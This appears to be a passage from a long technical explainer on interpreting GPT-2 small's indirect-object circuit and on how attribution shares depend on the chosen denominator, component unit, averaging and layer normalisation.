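The S-inhibition heads put about half their attention on the second "John", so they don't attend directly to the first one. An earlier head must have moved information about the first occurrence to the second "John". Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the answer through the S-inhibition heads' values and found four. Two are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John".

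The researchers then applied the same kind of test to these four heads. When they patched in output from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with different names in the same places, the effect was less than 8 percent of that amount. Most of the position signal therefore seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads, while most of the token signal does not. The S-inhibition heads may read the name directly from the second "John", whose vector initially contains that name's embedding.

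These percentages don't show what form the positional information takes. Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether the duplicate token heads copy information from GPT-2's position embeddings, but didn't have time.

### What "position" refers to

Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause changes several things at once, and the heads could be tracking any of them. The first "John" moves from the fourth word of the sentence to the second, and its distance from the second "John" grows from six tokens to eight. It also becomes the first name instead of the second, and comes before "and" instead of after it.

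Wang and colleagues tested the first possibility by patching in the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences with longer openings, which moved both occurrences of the repeated name later but kept the distance between them the same. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after, so absolute position appears not to matter. They expected most of the signal to be about the distance between the two occurrences, but the longer openings also left the order of the names and the word "and" unchanged, so the result fits explanations based on either of those equally well.

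Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in each attention layer of GPT-2 small. In the fifth layer, which contains one of the induction heads, they zeroed the features at the second occurrence of the repeated name, one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least some prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed.

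The researchers looked at the texts that activated these three features. All three responded to repeated words and appeared to depend on an earlier "and". Two mattered most when the repeated name had come before "and", and the third when it had come after. The layers containing the other induction head and one of the duplicate token heads had similar features. This suggested that the position signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

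Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without the autoencoders. They patched the outputs of the two attention layers that contain the induction heads, again at the second occurrence of the repeated name. In one experiment, the replacement outputs came from sentences with random names and with filler text added at the start and between the two occurrences. This changed the names, their absolute positions and the distance between them, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". In the other experiment, the only change to the sentences was replacing "and" with "alongside".

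They scored each result on a scale where 0 percent is the logit difference with both layers' outputs set to zero and 100 percent is the original logit difference. The first experiment recovered 93 percent and the second only 43 percent. The table lists these results beside those of the earlier tests, though Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads rather than these two layers.

| Change | Absolute position | Distance between occurrences | Order of names | Side of "and" | Result |
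|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the first two names | changed | changed | changed | changed | 3.55 → −0.99 |
| Longer opening | changed | same | same | same | 3.56 → 3.57 |
| Random names and two pieces of filler | changed | changed | same | same | 93% recovered |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | same | same | same | no "and" | 43% recovered |

The 93 percent result is strong evidence against distance. The 43 percent result shows that order alone can't explain the signal either, since replacing "and" left the order intact. But it doesn't fully support the researchers' hypothesis that only the side of "and" matters, because results for other replacements ranged from 29 percent for "including" to 68 percent for "plus". The heads may be responding to something broader, such as two names being joined as a pair, which "and" usually marks. The feature the researchers found in the third layer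 also responded to "or".

The scale makes the remaining 43 percent hard to interpret. Setting two whole layers' outputs to zero removes everything they contribute at that word, including information unrelated to position, so some of the recovery could come from restoring that other information. The duplicate token heads are also in other layers, which the researchers didn't patch, so those heads could still pass on a position signal computed from the original "and".

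The coefficient of 2.31 measures the effect of exchanging the names' places in these sentences, so it stays the same whichever description of the factor is right. Calling the factor "position" does affect what a reader would expect in other sentences, though. If the heads tracked distance, adding filler between the two occurrences should disrupt them and replacing "and" should not, but Kissane and colleagues found roughly the opposite.

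A different model can solve the same task using position in the literal sense. The tiny model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* receives only three name tokens between two markers, with no "and" to use. When the researcher trained the model without position embeddings, its accuracy fell from 100 to about 70 percent.

### A channel for choosing which name to avoid

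The studies above ask what the position signal is computed from. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how the S-inhibition heads pass it on, and started from the model's weights. In GPT-2 small, singular value decomposition splits a head's copying matrix $W_{OV}$ into 64 components, each of which can write only along a single direction. To see how strongly one matrix $W_1$ feeds into a later matrix $W_2$, the researchers used a composition score:

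$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

The double bars measure the overall size of a matrix, so the score is high when $W_1$ writes in directions that $W_2$ reads. Scores for whole heads were too noisy to reveal even the connections that Wang and colleagues had already found. Scores for single components were much clearer. In head 8.6, an S-inhibition head in layer 8, one component connected to a name mover's queries far more strongly than the others, with a score five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant components.

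Merullo and colleagues then deleted such components from the weights one at a time and measured the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. For most of the heads, deleting the dominant component reduced this gap by 7 to 14 percent. This is a noticeable effect, given that each head has 64 components and the other three heads still worked.

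The researchers also replaced one head's output with a fixed vector along its dominant direction and varied the vector's length and sign. One sign made the name mover attend less to the first name, and the opposite sign made it attend less to the second. The effect was the same whichever name was correct, so the change helped on half of the 200 prompts and hurt on the other half. Because the vector came from the weights, it contained no information about the names in the sentence. A single direction can therefore control which position the name mover attends to less, which supports the separation between position and token that Wang and colleagues had made using prompts.

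A further test patched the channel's activations between closely matched sentences. This lowered the logit difference by 97.5 percent, but the model switched to the other name in only 35 percent of cases. The figures are compatible, since a 97.5 percent fall leaves the average preference close to zero, but they give rather different impressions of how much the channel controls the answer.

The channel also works in longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one of them, and had it predict the missing one. Varying one component could direct the name mover only to the first or last object. Varying three components gave a space in which different regions corresponded to different objects in the list. On lists of three, choosing the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became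 small and began to break up. In these lists the channel seems to hold an item's place in the order, which is more general than holding which side of "and" a name is on. Both descriptions can be right if earlier heads use "and" to decide which name to avoid and the channel then carries the result as "first" or "second".

The name "S-inhibition" is also only partly accurate. Kissane and colleagues traced features from the fifth layer through head 8.6 to a name mover's attention to the second name. When the repeated name first appeared after "and", these features lowered attention to the second name, as expected. When it first appeared before "and", they raised attention to the second name, which was then the correct answer. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62 percent of the variance in this part of the attention score. So the head seems partly to promote the right name, rather than suppress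 the wrong one, on half of the sentence types.

### What a decomposition of the weights finds in head 8.6

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, examined the same head with a method that needs no list of factors. They approximate each weight matrix's output as a sum over learned components:

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\, (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

Each component reads the input $x$ along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The gate $g_c$ is either 1 or 0, and after training only about 32 components per matrix are on at a time. The method also ties each gate to a feature of the residual stream, so a researcher can label a component from the text that switches it on. Cao and colleagues trained 442,368 of these components across GPT-2 small's 72 attention and MLP matrices.

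Cao and colleagues analysed the name task on a single prompt, about Mary and John. At the second "John", the important value components in head 8.6 respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones. These components receive input from a duplicate token head and an induction head, consistent with the connections Wang and colleagues found. Cao and colleagues also deleted one query component and one key component from the weights. This greatly reduced the head's attention from the end of the sentence to the second "John", which is good evidence about where the head attends.

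What the head writes is less clear. Its most important output components include one that promotes female pronouns, one that promotes male pronouns, one that signals that a name comes next and one that suppresses certain names. The female-pronoun component contributes little to a name mover's queries, but the other three feed into them. None of the components is labeled as carrying position.

This is consistent with the six-dataset experiment. A single prompt presents the names in only one order, so the analysis could not show which components change with the order. The researchers ran a separate test for components that respond to repeated names, but it compared first and later occurrences of a name, not their positions in the sentence. They also acknowledge that some of their components are too broad and that they don't fully understand many of the others.

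A component that promotes male or female words could help choose between "Mary" and "John" without identifying either name, but it could not help choose between two names of the same gender. Wang and colleagues drew names at random from a list of 100, so their averages probably include many same-gender pairs, and the token signal they measured is unlikely to be gender alone.

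## What should the percentage be a percentage of?

Position's share is 70 percent when calculated from the fitted rule's coefficients, but there are other ways to calculate it. The percentages in the table below range from 70 to 128 percent. They are new calculations from values published by Wang and colleagues, who did not publish any shares.

### Five shares from six measurements

| Calculation | Position | Token | Position's share |
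|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of the fitted rule | 2.31 | 0.99 | 2.31 / 3.30 = 70% |
| Invert each signal, starting from the original | 3.55 − (−0.99) = 4.54 | 3.55 − 1.77 = 1.78 | 4.54 / 6.32 = 72% |
| Invert position but only randomise the token | 4.54 | 3.55 − 2.45 = 1.10 | 4.54 / 5.64 = 80% |
| Variance over the six measurements | 5.35 | 0.65 | 5.35 / 6.01 = 89% |
| Drop divided by the original logit difference | 4.54 | 1.78 | 4.54 / 3.55 = 128% |

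The variance row starts from the average of the six measurements, 0.28. The averages for the original and inverted position signals (2.59 and −2.04) are each 2.313 from that average, a squared distance of 5.35. The token averages are 1.28 (original), 0.25 (random) and −0.70 (inverted), and their squared distances from 0.28 average 0.65. Subtracting 5.35 and 0.65 from the variance of all six measurements, 6.01, leaves about 0.01, or 0.2 percent, for the interaction between the two signals.

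Interaction therefore can't explain why the shares differ so much. If the fitted rule held exactly, there would be no interaction, and the five calculations would still give 70, 70, 82, 89 and 140 percent. Only the gap between the first two rows would disappear. That gap arises because inverting the token lowers the output by 1.78 logits when the position signal is original and by 2.17 when it is inverted, and the second row uses only the smaller figure.

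The 80 percent figure comes from unequal reference values, which inflate the share of whichever signal the researcher inverted. If randomising position had half the effect of inverting it, the values would be 2.27 for position and 1.10 for the other signal, and position's share would be 67 percent. The half is a guess, because the experiment did not include a random condition for position.

The 89 percent comes mostly from squaring. Position's coefficient is about 2.3 times the token's, but its square is about 5.4 times as large, so measuring by variance increases the larger factor's share. Squaring alone raises position's share from 70 to 85 percent, which is the figure for the four measurements without random names. The two random-name measurements add the other 4 points, because the token signal in those sentences is close to its average and adds almost nothing to the token's variance,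 while position varies as much as before. A dataset with more random names would give position an even larger share of the variance in the same network.

The same caution applies to other variance figures. In the elliptic-curve study described earlier, all attention heads together accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits. If attention and the rest of the network varied independently, 15 percent of the variance would be about 30 percent of the summed standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares the variance figure with a share of logits will underestimate attention's contribution.

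The 128 percent instead measures how much of the model's preference for "Mary" disappears when one signal is inverted. At 100 percent the model would have no preference between the names, and above that it prefers "John". The token's figure on this scale is 50 percent. The two figures can add up to more than 100 percent, here 178, because they are not shares of one total.

The 70 and 72 percent figures are the fairest for comparing the two signals in this experiment, because both calculations treat the signals alike. The variance share is useful for explaining why the logit difference varies across a particular set of sentences.

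Taking logarithms can change a share as much as squaring does. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) describes an event that happens only when two causes are both present, the first with a probability of one in a billion and the second with a probability of one in ten. On a logarithmic scale, the first cause gets 90 percent of the credit, because it accounts for nine of the ten factors of ten that make the event rare. On a plain probability scale, it gets about 10 percent, because the event still happens only one time in ten when that cause is present. The Shapley value, which averages a cause's effect over the orders in which the causes could be added, gives it about 55 percent. Researchers who study language models face a similar choice between dividing up a logit difference and dividing up a probability.

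### When contributions cancel

In the original sentences, the token and position signals both favour "Mary". If only the token signal is inverted, the fitted rule gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32 logits. Position's share of the total is now 175 percent and the token's is −75 percent. The rule gives each signal the same strength as before, but the total is smaller because the signals now have opposite signs.

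Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel. If three components contribute +6, +5 and −10 logits, a researcher can divide each contribution by the net total (6 + 5 − 10 = 1), the positive total (6 + 5 = 11), or the absolute total (6 + 5 + 10 = 21).

| Contribution | Share of the net total | Share of the positive total | Share of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 600% | 55% | 29% |
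| +5 | 500% | 45% | 24% |
| −10 | −1,000% | none | 48% |

A share of the net total compares a contribution with the final result. These shares add up to 100 percent, but a share of 600 percent isn't part of a whole in the ordinary sense. A share of the positive total measures how much of the push toward the answer came from a component, and ignores everything that opposed the answer. A share of the absolute total measures how much of the push in both directions came from a component. The component with the largest share by this measure works against the answer, and a chart that omits the signs would hide this.

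No shared denominator can turn a mixture of positive and negative amounts into percentages that are all zero or above, because dividing amounts with opposite signs by the same number gives results with opposite signs. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026), a paper on dividing a player's credit among several groups, proves this. Using the positive total avoids negative percentages only because the researcher leaves out the −10, and using the absolute total avoids them only because the researcher drops its minus sign.

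Some researchers divide by the positive total but keep the negative contributions, which would give the third component −91 percent. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do this in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, with a method that traces credit backward from an answer to the words of the prompt. On the name task, they measured credit toward the repeated name, "John", instead of the correct one. In one model with 1.4 billion parameters, the second "John" received −39.6 percent of the positive credit. They attribute this to the model using this word to suppress the name.

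Chen and colleagues also ran three older methods on GPT-2 small with the same denominator. The first "John" received 22 percent of the positive credit toward "John" by their own method and 11, 44 and 52 percent by the others. A common denominator doesn't make shares from different methods comparable, because the methods divide the credit differently before anyone calculates a percentage. Chen and colleagues note that no ground truth exists for choosing between them.

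### Fifty-three components or twenty-four thousand

The choice of total can change a finding by a factor of several hundred. In *Through the Looking Glass*, a single-author preprint from September, Oskin (2026) asked how many components it takes to account for 90 percent of a prediction. He trained his own model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components, each one MLP unit or one channel of an attention head. He measured each component's direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token, relative to the average token, then added these contributions up, largest first, until they reached 90 percent of the total.

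With +6, +5 and −10, this takes one component for the net total, since 6 is already more than 0.9. It takes two for the positive total and three for the absolute total. In Oskin's model the counts were:

| Total | Components needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|
| Net | 53 |
| Positive | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 23,971 |

These are medians over the same 115 predictions, in all of which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 30 percent.

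Oskin argues that the percentage should be of the net total. The logit is the sum of signed contributions, so dividing by the absolute total counts contributions against an answer as part of the explanation for it. In his main model the negative contributions add up to about twenty times the net, and across eighteen models the median is seven times. Ignoring them would be a mistake if they came from a rival circuit, but he looked for components dedicated to suppressing a particular wrong token and found none. The negative total is made up of tens of thousands of small contributions, which he attributes to the ordinary work of carrying information from layer to layer.

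His comparison of the model's chosen token with a plausible alternative, at positions where one existed, supports him. In six models, the positive contributions to the alternative were 94 to 99 percent as large as those to the chosen token, so the positive total barely distinguishes the two. The net push toward the alternative was 63 to 84 percent as large as the push toward the chosen token, and a random token received no net push. The net total is therefore more specific to the chosen token, although most of what it measures also goes to the alternative.

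The evidence that the rest is overhead is weaker. Oskin fitted one fixed linear map per layer to predict what the layer adds from what it receives, and reports that the map accounts for 74 percent of the addition. This is a ratio of lengths, and as a share of squared length, the more usual convention for explained variance, it would be about 55 percent. A fixed map can also help produce the answer. When Oskin replaced the components at a position with these maps, the model still predicted the same token about a quarter of the time.

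Saying that 53 components "carry" 90 percent of a prediction can also mislead. If the net is 1 and the negative contributions total −20, the positive ones must total 21. The top 53 components contribute 0.9, which is only about 4 percent of the positive total. This figure is approximate because it combines medians. The other 46,000 components do add up to just a tenth of the net, as Oskin's argument requires, but only because their positive and negative contributions, each roughly 20 in size, nearly cancel.

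He also found that the count hardly depends on the 90 percent threshold, since reaching 99 percent takes only 1.16 to 1.25 times as many components. But the running total passes 100 percent after 60 or 70 components and keeps rising to about 2,100 percent before the negative contributions bring it back down, so the 53 components are better described as a small set whose contributions happen to add up to most of the result.

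In Oskin's removal tests, removing the components with the largest signed contributions affected the predicted token more specifically than removing those with the largest absolute contributions. This is a good reason to keep the signs when ranking components. But the tests also don't show whether to divide by the net or the positive total, because both totals use the same ranking and differ only in where the list stops.

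Some negative contributions come from identifiable components. On the name task, Wang and colleagues found two "negative name mover heads", which attend to names as the name movers do but lower the score of the name they attend to. To test this, they passed names through the heads' copying matrices with the sign reversed. The name was among the top five output tokens 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head. They speculate that these heads help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong. A list that stops at 90 percent of the net would omit these heads, because it contains only positive contributions.

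Sometimes a network relies on cancellation to compute its output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of edge detection in the retina. Cells respond to edges because inhibition cancels excitation wherever the image is uniform. The net in those regions is zero, so a researcher who looked only at net amounts would miss how the retina finds edges.

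Liu and colleagues found something similar in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The researchers traced all 16,384 paths from this neuron through the next two layers. The positive and negative paths for 3 were about as strong as those for the digits 8 and 9, where the neuron had a large net effect, but for 3 they cancelled out. The study covered image classifiers and a model of the retina, so it doesn't show whether the opposing contributions in a language model are meaningful or overhead.

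The choice of total can even reverse a comparison between models. Oskin trained variants of his model that differ mainly in the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each MLP unit:

| Activation function | Net | Positive | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU (main model) | 53 | 11,974 | 23,971 |
| Sigmoid, simplest version | 26 | 8,097 | 16,429 |
| ReLU | 32 | 1,527 | 3,133 |

The sigmoid model needs the fewest components when measured against the net total, but the ReLU model needs the fewest, by a factor of about five, when measured against either of the other totals. The small differences in the first column need some caution because the net count ranged from 45 to 107 among the successfully trained runs when Oskin retrained the main model with other random starting values.

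### Heads or channels

A researcher also has to decide what counts as one component. Suppose the +6 and the −10 come from two channels of the same attention head. Counted together as one head, they contribute −4. The net total is still 1, so the remaining component, +5, keeps its 500 percent share. But the positive total falls from 11 to 5, which raises that component's share from 45 to 100 percent, and the absolute total falls from 21 to 9, which raises its share from 24 to 56 percent. Merging components can hide cancellation, but it can't change the net total, which is an advantage of using that total.

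The digit network shows the same effect. When Liu and colleagues grouped the paths by the neuron they pass through in the next layer, most of these neurons appeared to push in only one direction. When they counted the paths individually, the positive and negative amounts were larger, but their sum was the same.

The list of important components depends on the unit counted, even when the researcher uses the net total. Each attention head in Oskin's model has 64 channels. When he counted whole heads instead of channels, the number of components needed for 90 percent of the net fell from 53 to 24, and attention's apparent share rose from 27 to 45 percent, although the model and its predictions were the same. A likely reason is that many channels are too small to make the list individually but add up to a large contribution as a head. If 64 channels contribute 0.05 logits each, the head contributes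 3.2 and may rank above every MLP unit.

Oskin prefers channels because a channel and an MLP unit are the same kind of object, a number multiplied by a fixed output vector. That makes sense for comparing attention with MLPs. The head is the more natural unit for studying what a particular head does, since all its channels share one attention pattern.

A circuit's percentage size also depends on the unit. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, which are 18 percent of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They report the circuit as 1.1 percent of the model because they count each head separately at every token position and include only the positions where it plays a part. The smaller figure uses more information about where the heads matter, but it also depends on sentence length, since each extra token adds 144 head-position pairs to the total.

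### Totals near zero

Shares of the net total become unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If the third contribution in the earlier example were −10.9 instead of −10, the net would be 0.1 and the first component's share would jump from 600 to 6,000 percent. At −11 the net is 0 and the share is undefined. At −12 the net is −1, so the component that adds 6 logits to the answer has a share of −600 percent, while the one that subtracts 12 has a share of 1,200 percent.

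Oskin also traced which earlier components feed into each component that supports a prediction, using the net total of those inputs as the denominator. That total was zero or negative for a third of the components he examined in his main model and for more than half in a sigmoid model. The signed count has no meaning in those cases, so he took medians over the rest. His comparison of the two models at this stage therefore leaves out a larger fraction of the sigmoid model's components.

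Chen and colleagues need a denominator that works in every case, because their method divides credit again at each step back through the network. One near-zero total could inflate the credit enormously, and later steps would pass the error on. They therefore set a minimum size for the denominator. For contributions $r_i$, they divide by

$$\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big) \cdot \max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\; \beta \sum_i |r_i|\Big)$$

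with $\beta = 0.8$. This is the net total unless its size falls below 80 percent of the absolute total, in which case they use 80 percent of the absolute total and keep the sign of the net.

For +6, +5 and −10, the net is 1 and the minimum is 0.8 × 21 = 16.8. The shares become 36, 30 and −60 percent. These are far more manageable than 600, 500 and −1,000, but they add up to only 6 percent, so 94 percent of the credit is lost at this step. The minimum also applies quite often. When contributions are mostly positive, it takes effect once the negative ones total more than a ninth of the positive ones.

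Chen and colleagues tested several values of $\beta$ on 15 short prompts. They removed input words in order of credit and checked whether the most credited words mattered more to the prediction than the least credited ones. With $\beta = 0$, which gives the net total, they did for 53 percent of the prompts, about what a random order would achieve. With every value tested from 0.2 to 2, they did for all 15 prompts. At $\beta = 1$ the size of the denominator always equals the absolute total, so the experiment in effect compares the two totals and shows that the net total fails in a calculation with many steps. Oskin's main count avoids the build-up of errors because he divides only once, at the output.

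The test checks only the order of the words, though. In the three-component example, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the first component's share from 143 to 36 percent and leaves the order unchanged. The stable results are good evidence that $\beta$ has little effect on the ranking, but it might still have a large effect on the percentages.

### Averaging over prompts

Most published shares summarise many prompts, and the result depends on whether the researcher divides or averages first. Suppose a factor contributes 2 logits to a total of 4 on one sentence, and 1 logit to a total of 0.2 on another. The shares are 50 and 500 percent, with a mean of 275 percent. If the researcher averages the logits first, the factor contributes 1.5 of 2.1, or 71 percent. The second sentence dominates the mean of the shares because its total is so small.

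The six values from the name task are averages over many sentences, so all five shares in the first table are ratios of means. They don't show how much position's share varies from sentence to sentence. The circuit's performance figure of 87 percent is also a ratio of means, because Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before comparing the circuit with the full model. Such a ratio can hide errors that cancel. If the full model had a logit difference of 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit had 8 and 0, the circuit would score 100 percent.

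Averaging the shares of individual sentences would expose those errors but create others. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in about 700 of the 100,000 test sentences. The total is negative in those sentences, so their shares would have the wrong sign. Other sentences presumably have totals just above zero, which could make their shares very large. A mean of ratios is safer when the denominator can't get close to zero.

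A head's average share also depends on how many prompts the average includes. Chen and colleagues report the mean share of credit that each head receives when they trace back from a later head, and they count a head as zero on runs where it receives too little credit to appear. One induction head averaged 3.01 percent on the name task and 0.25 percent on similar sentences without a repeated name. It appeared in 95 percent of the runs on the first set but only 57 percent on the second. If the average included only runs in which the head appeared, its share on the second set would be 0.44 percent. The drop is large either way, but counting the zeros makes it look somewhat larger.

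In one of Oskin's experiments, the result reverses depending on whether one takes the median before or after dividing. At one position, he kept only a prediction's main components or only the same number of random ones, and measured the harm to later predictions. The median harm was 0.090 with the main components and 0.071 with the random ones, so the main components did 27 percent worse. When he divided the two amounts separately for each prediction, the median ratio was 0.98, so the main components did 2 percent better. Oskin uses the second figure to argue that the two sets are equally useful for later words. It suits that purpose better because it compares both sets on the same prediction.

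## How does the network's own normalisation change the accounting?

The totals in the previous section were ones that a researcher chooses to divide by. The network also does a division of its own, which the calculations so far have mostly left aside. Just before GPT-2 scores the candidate tokens, a layer called LayerNorm rescales the residual stream:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

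Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the numbers in the stream, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each number by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. All of these steps except the division are linear, so researchers can fold them into the neighbouring weights. The division is not linear because $\sigma$ depends on what every component has written to the stream.

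### A sum with a shared divisor

Gao and Gao include the division when they split the lead of the correct label $y$ over the other label $y'$:

$$\text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y') = \frac{w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, the $a_i$ are the heads' outputs and the $m_l$ are the MLPs' outputs. The vector $w$ is the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors with the gain folded in, and $\rho$ is the root mean square of the numbers in the final stream. They compared this sum with the model's output on every prompt and found a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. Rounding probably explains most of this error, since they ran the models in a 16-bit format.

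Every term has the same divisor $\rho$, so on a single prompt $\rho$ changes the contributions in logits but not their shares. It does affect averages over prompts, because a prompt with a large $\rho$ gets less weight. In GPT-2, the bias $\beta$ also adds a constant to the logit difference that belongs to no component.

The sum is exact only for the value of $\rho$ observed in that run. Removing a component changes the stream's length, which changes $\rho$ and therefore every other component's contribution. For example, the components of the two-number stream in the first section wrote (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.25, 0.5), and the answer direction was (2, −1). The final stream is (1.75, 0.5), so $\rho$ is 1.29 and the logit difference is 3.0 / 1.29 = 2.3.

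| Component removed | Contribution with $\rho$ frozen | $\rho$ after removal | Logit difference after removal | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1.9 | 0.18 | 0.5 / 0.18 = 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Head B | +1.2 | 1.13 | 1.5 / 1.13 = 1.3 | +1.0 |
| MLP | −0.8 | 1.41 | 4.0 / 1.41 = 2.8 | −0.5 |
| Sum | +2.3 | | | 0.0 |

Head A is the largest contributor when $\rho$ is frozen, but removing it raises the logit difference because it also supplied most of the stream's length. Head B's contribution rises from 1.2 to 8.5 logits and the MLP's changes from −0.8 to −5.7, although both still write the same vectors to the stream.

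The actual drops happen to add up to roughly zero here, but drops from removing whole components can have any total. If two components write (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the answer direction is (1, 1), removing either one lowers the logit difference by about 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Only the effects of very small changes always cancel out. Making the whole stream 10 percent shorter leaves the normalised stream unchanged, so shrinking every component by the same fraction has no effect on the output. If $M$ is the logit difference and $x$ the final stream, shrinking a component $c$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ lowers the logit difference by approximately

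$$\varepsilon M \left( \frac{w \cdot c}{w \cdot x} - \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \right)$$

The first fraction is the component's share of the logit difference. The second is its share of the stream's squared length, calculated with the same formula that gave the sparse autoencoder features their weights. For Head A these are 83 and 87 percent, so shrinking it by a small amount helps the correct answer. Each set of shares adds up to 100 percent, so the differences between the two shares add up to zero across all components.

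The frozen sum therefore describes how the components make up the output of one run, not what a small change to one of them would do. In a real stream of 768 numbers, a single head seldom contributes this much of the vector's length, so the gap should usually be smaller than in this example.

### The size of the error in GPT-2

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the direct logit attribution of every head in GPT-2 small with its direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. Direct logit attribution uses the observed divisor, whereas they calculated the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49 percent of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 66 percent.

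The researchers also made a version of GPT-2 small without the division. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average in one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement, for 300 steps in total. Its prediction loss on filtered text was 2.88, compared with 2.79 for the original. In this version the error was exactly zero, as expected from the algebra. A control model given the same amount of extra training but with its LayerNorm kept had an error of 58 percent, so the training did not remove the error.

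Baroni and colleagues also used these models to test whether LayerNorm causes much of the error in attribution patching. This method uses less compute than patching and estimates its effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. Researchers had suspected LayerNorm because the estimate is zero for any change that points along the stream. The test patched the residual stream before each layer on 480 name-task prompts. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate, which suggests that the error comes from the network's other nonlinear steps.

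*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that when a head is missing, the change in the final LayerNorm's scale offsets around 30 percent of the head's direct effect on average across several models. As in the example above, setting a head's output to zero can even increase the logit difference when the head's direct effect is positive. The 30 percent is an average over the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects. The calculation also limits each percentage to between 0 and 100, so cases in which the new scale made the damage worse count as zero.

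A component can also affect the output only through the divisor. Suppose an MLP unit writes a long vector in a direction that favours no token, so it contributes zero to every logit difference. If it doubles $\rho$, a logit difference of 3 becomes 1.5, and the odds between the two tokens fall from 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. The shares of all the other components stay the same, so a table of shares wouldn't show the change.

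GPT-2's confidence neurons appear to work this way. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of each of the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium with its average. This increased the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible tokens, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. The researchers suspect that losing the effect of these neurons is only part of the reason.

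### A norm between the heads and the stream

GPT-2, Llama and Qwen normalise the input to a block of attention heads and add the block's output to the residual stream unchanged. The OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models from the Allen Institute for AI instead normalise the output before adding it, so the heads' raw outputs do not add up to what enters the stream.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes how this produced a wrong result in a study of how models refuse requests. He wanted to know which components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct write along a direction associated with refusal. He added up the embedding and the raw outputs of the heads and MLPs along that direction, then divided the sum by what the stream actually contained along it. The ratio should have been 1, but it was 3.05.

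The correction uses the same frozen divisor as before. For a given token, RMSNorm multiplies each number in the block's output $x$ by a fixed amount:

$$g = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2) + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying each head's output by $g$ gives what that head adds to the stream. If two heads write 4 and 2 along some direction and the norm divides both by 3, they add 1.33 and 0.67, for a total of 2 instead of 6. With this correction the ratio in OLMo-3 went from 3.05 to 0.9999.

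The correction changes shares as well as totals, because the norm rescales different blocks by different amounts. In OLMo-3, it raised the MLPs' fraction of the writing to the stream from 0.23 to 0.38. The corrected amounts are exact only for the observed run, because removing one head changes $g$ for its whole block. The other heads in that layer then add different amounts to the stream, even though their outputs are the same.

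The original analysis checked only that the sum reached 90 percent of the true value, so a sum of 305 percent passed. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. This catches a missing norm, but an overshoot in one layer could still cancel an undershoot in another.

The measurement comes from one model in one research programme, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves replication by other groups to future work. Any model that normalises a block's output should need this kind of correction, because the need follows from the architecture, but the factor of three may well differ in other models.

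### Raw logits and the margin

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but a researcher who tracks only the correct token's logit will count that amount as an effect. Suppose removing some components raises the correct token's logit from 12 to 15 and the runner-up's from 9 to 13. The correct token's logit has risen by 3, but its lead has fallen from 3 to 2.

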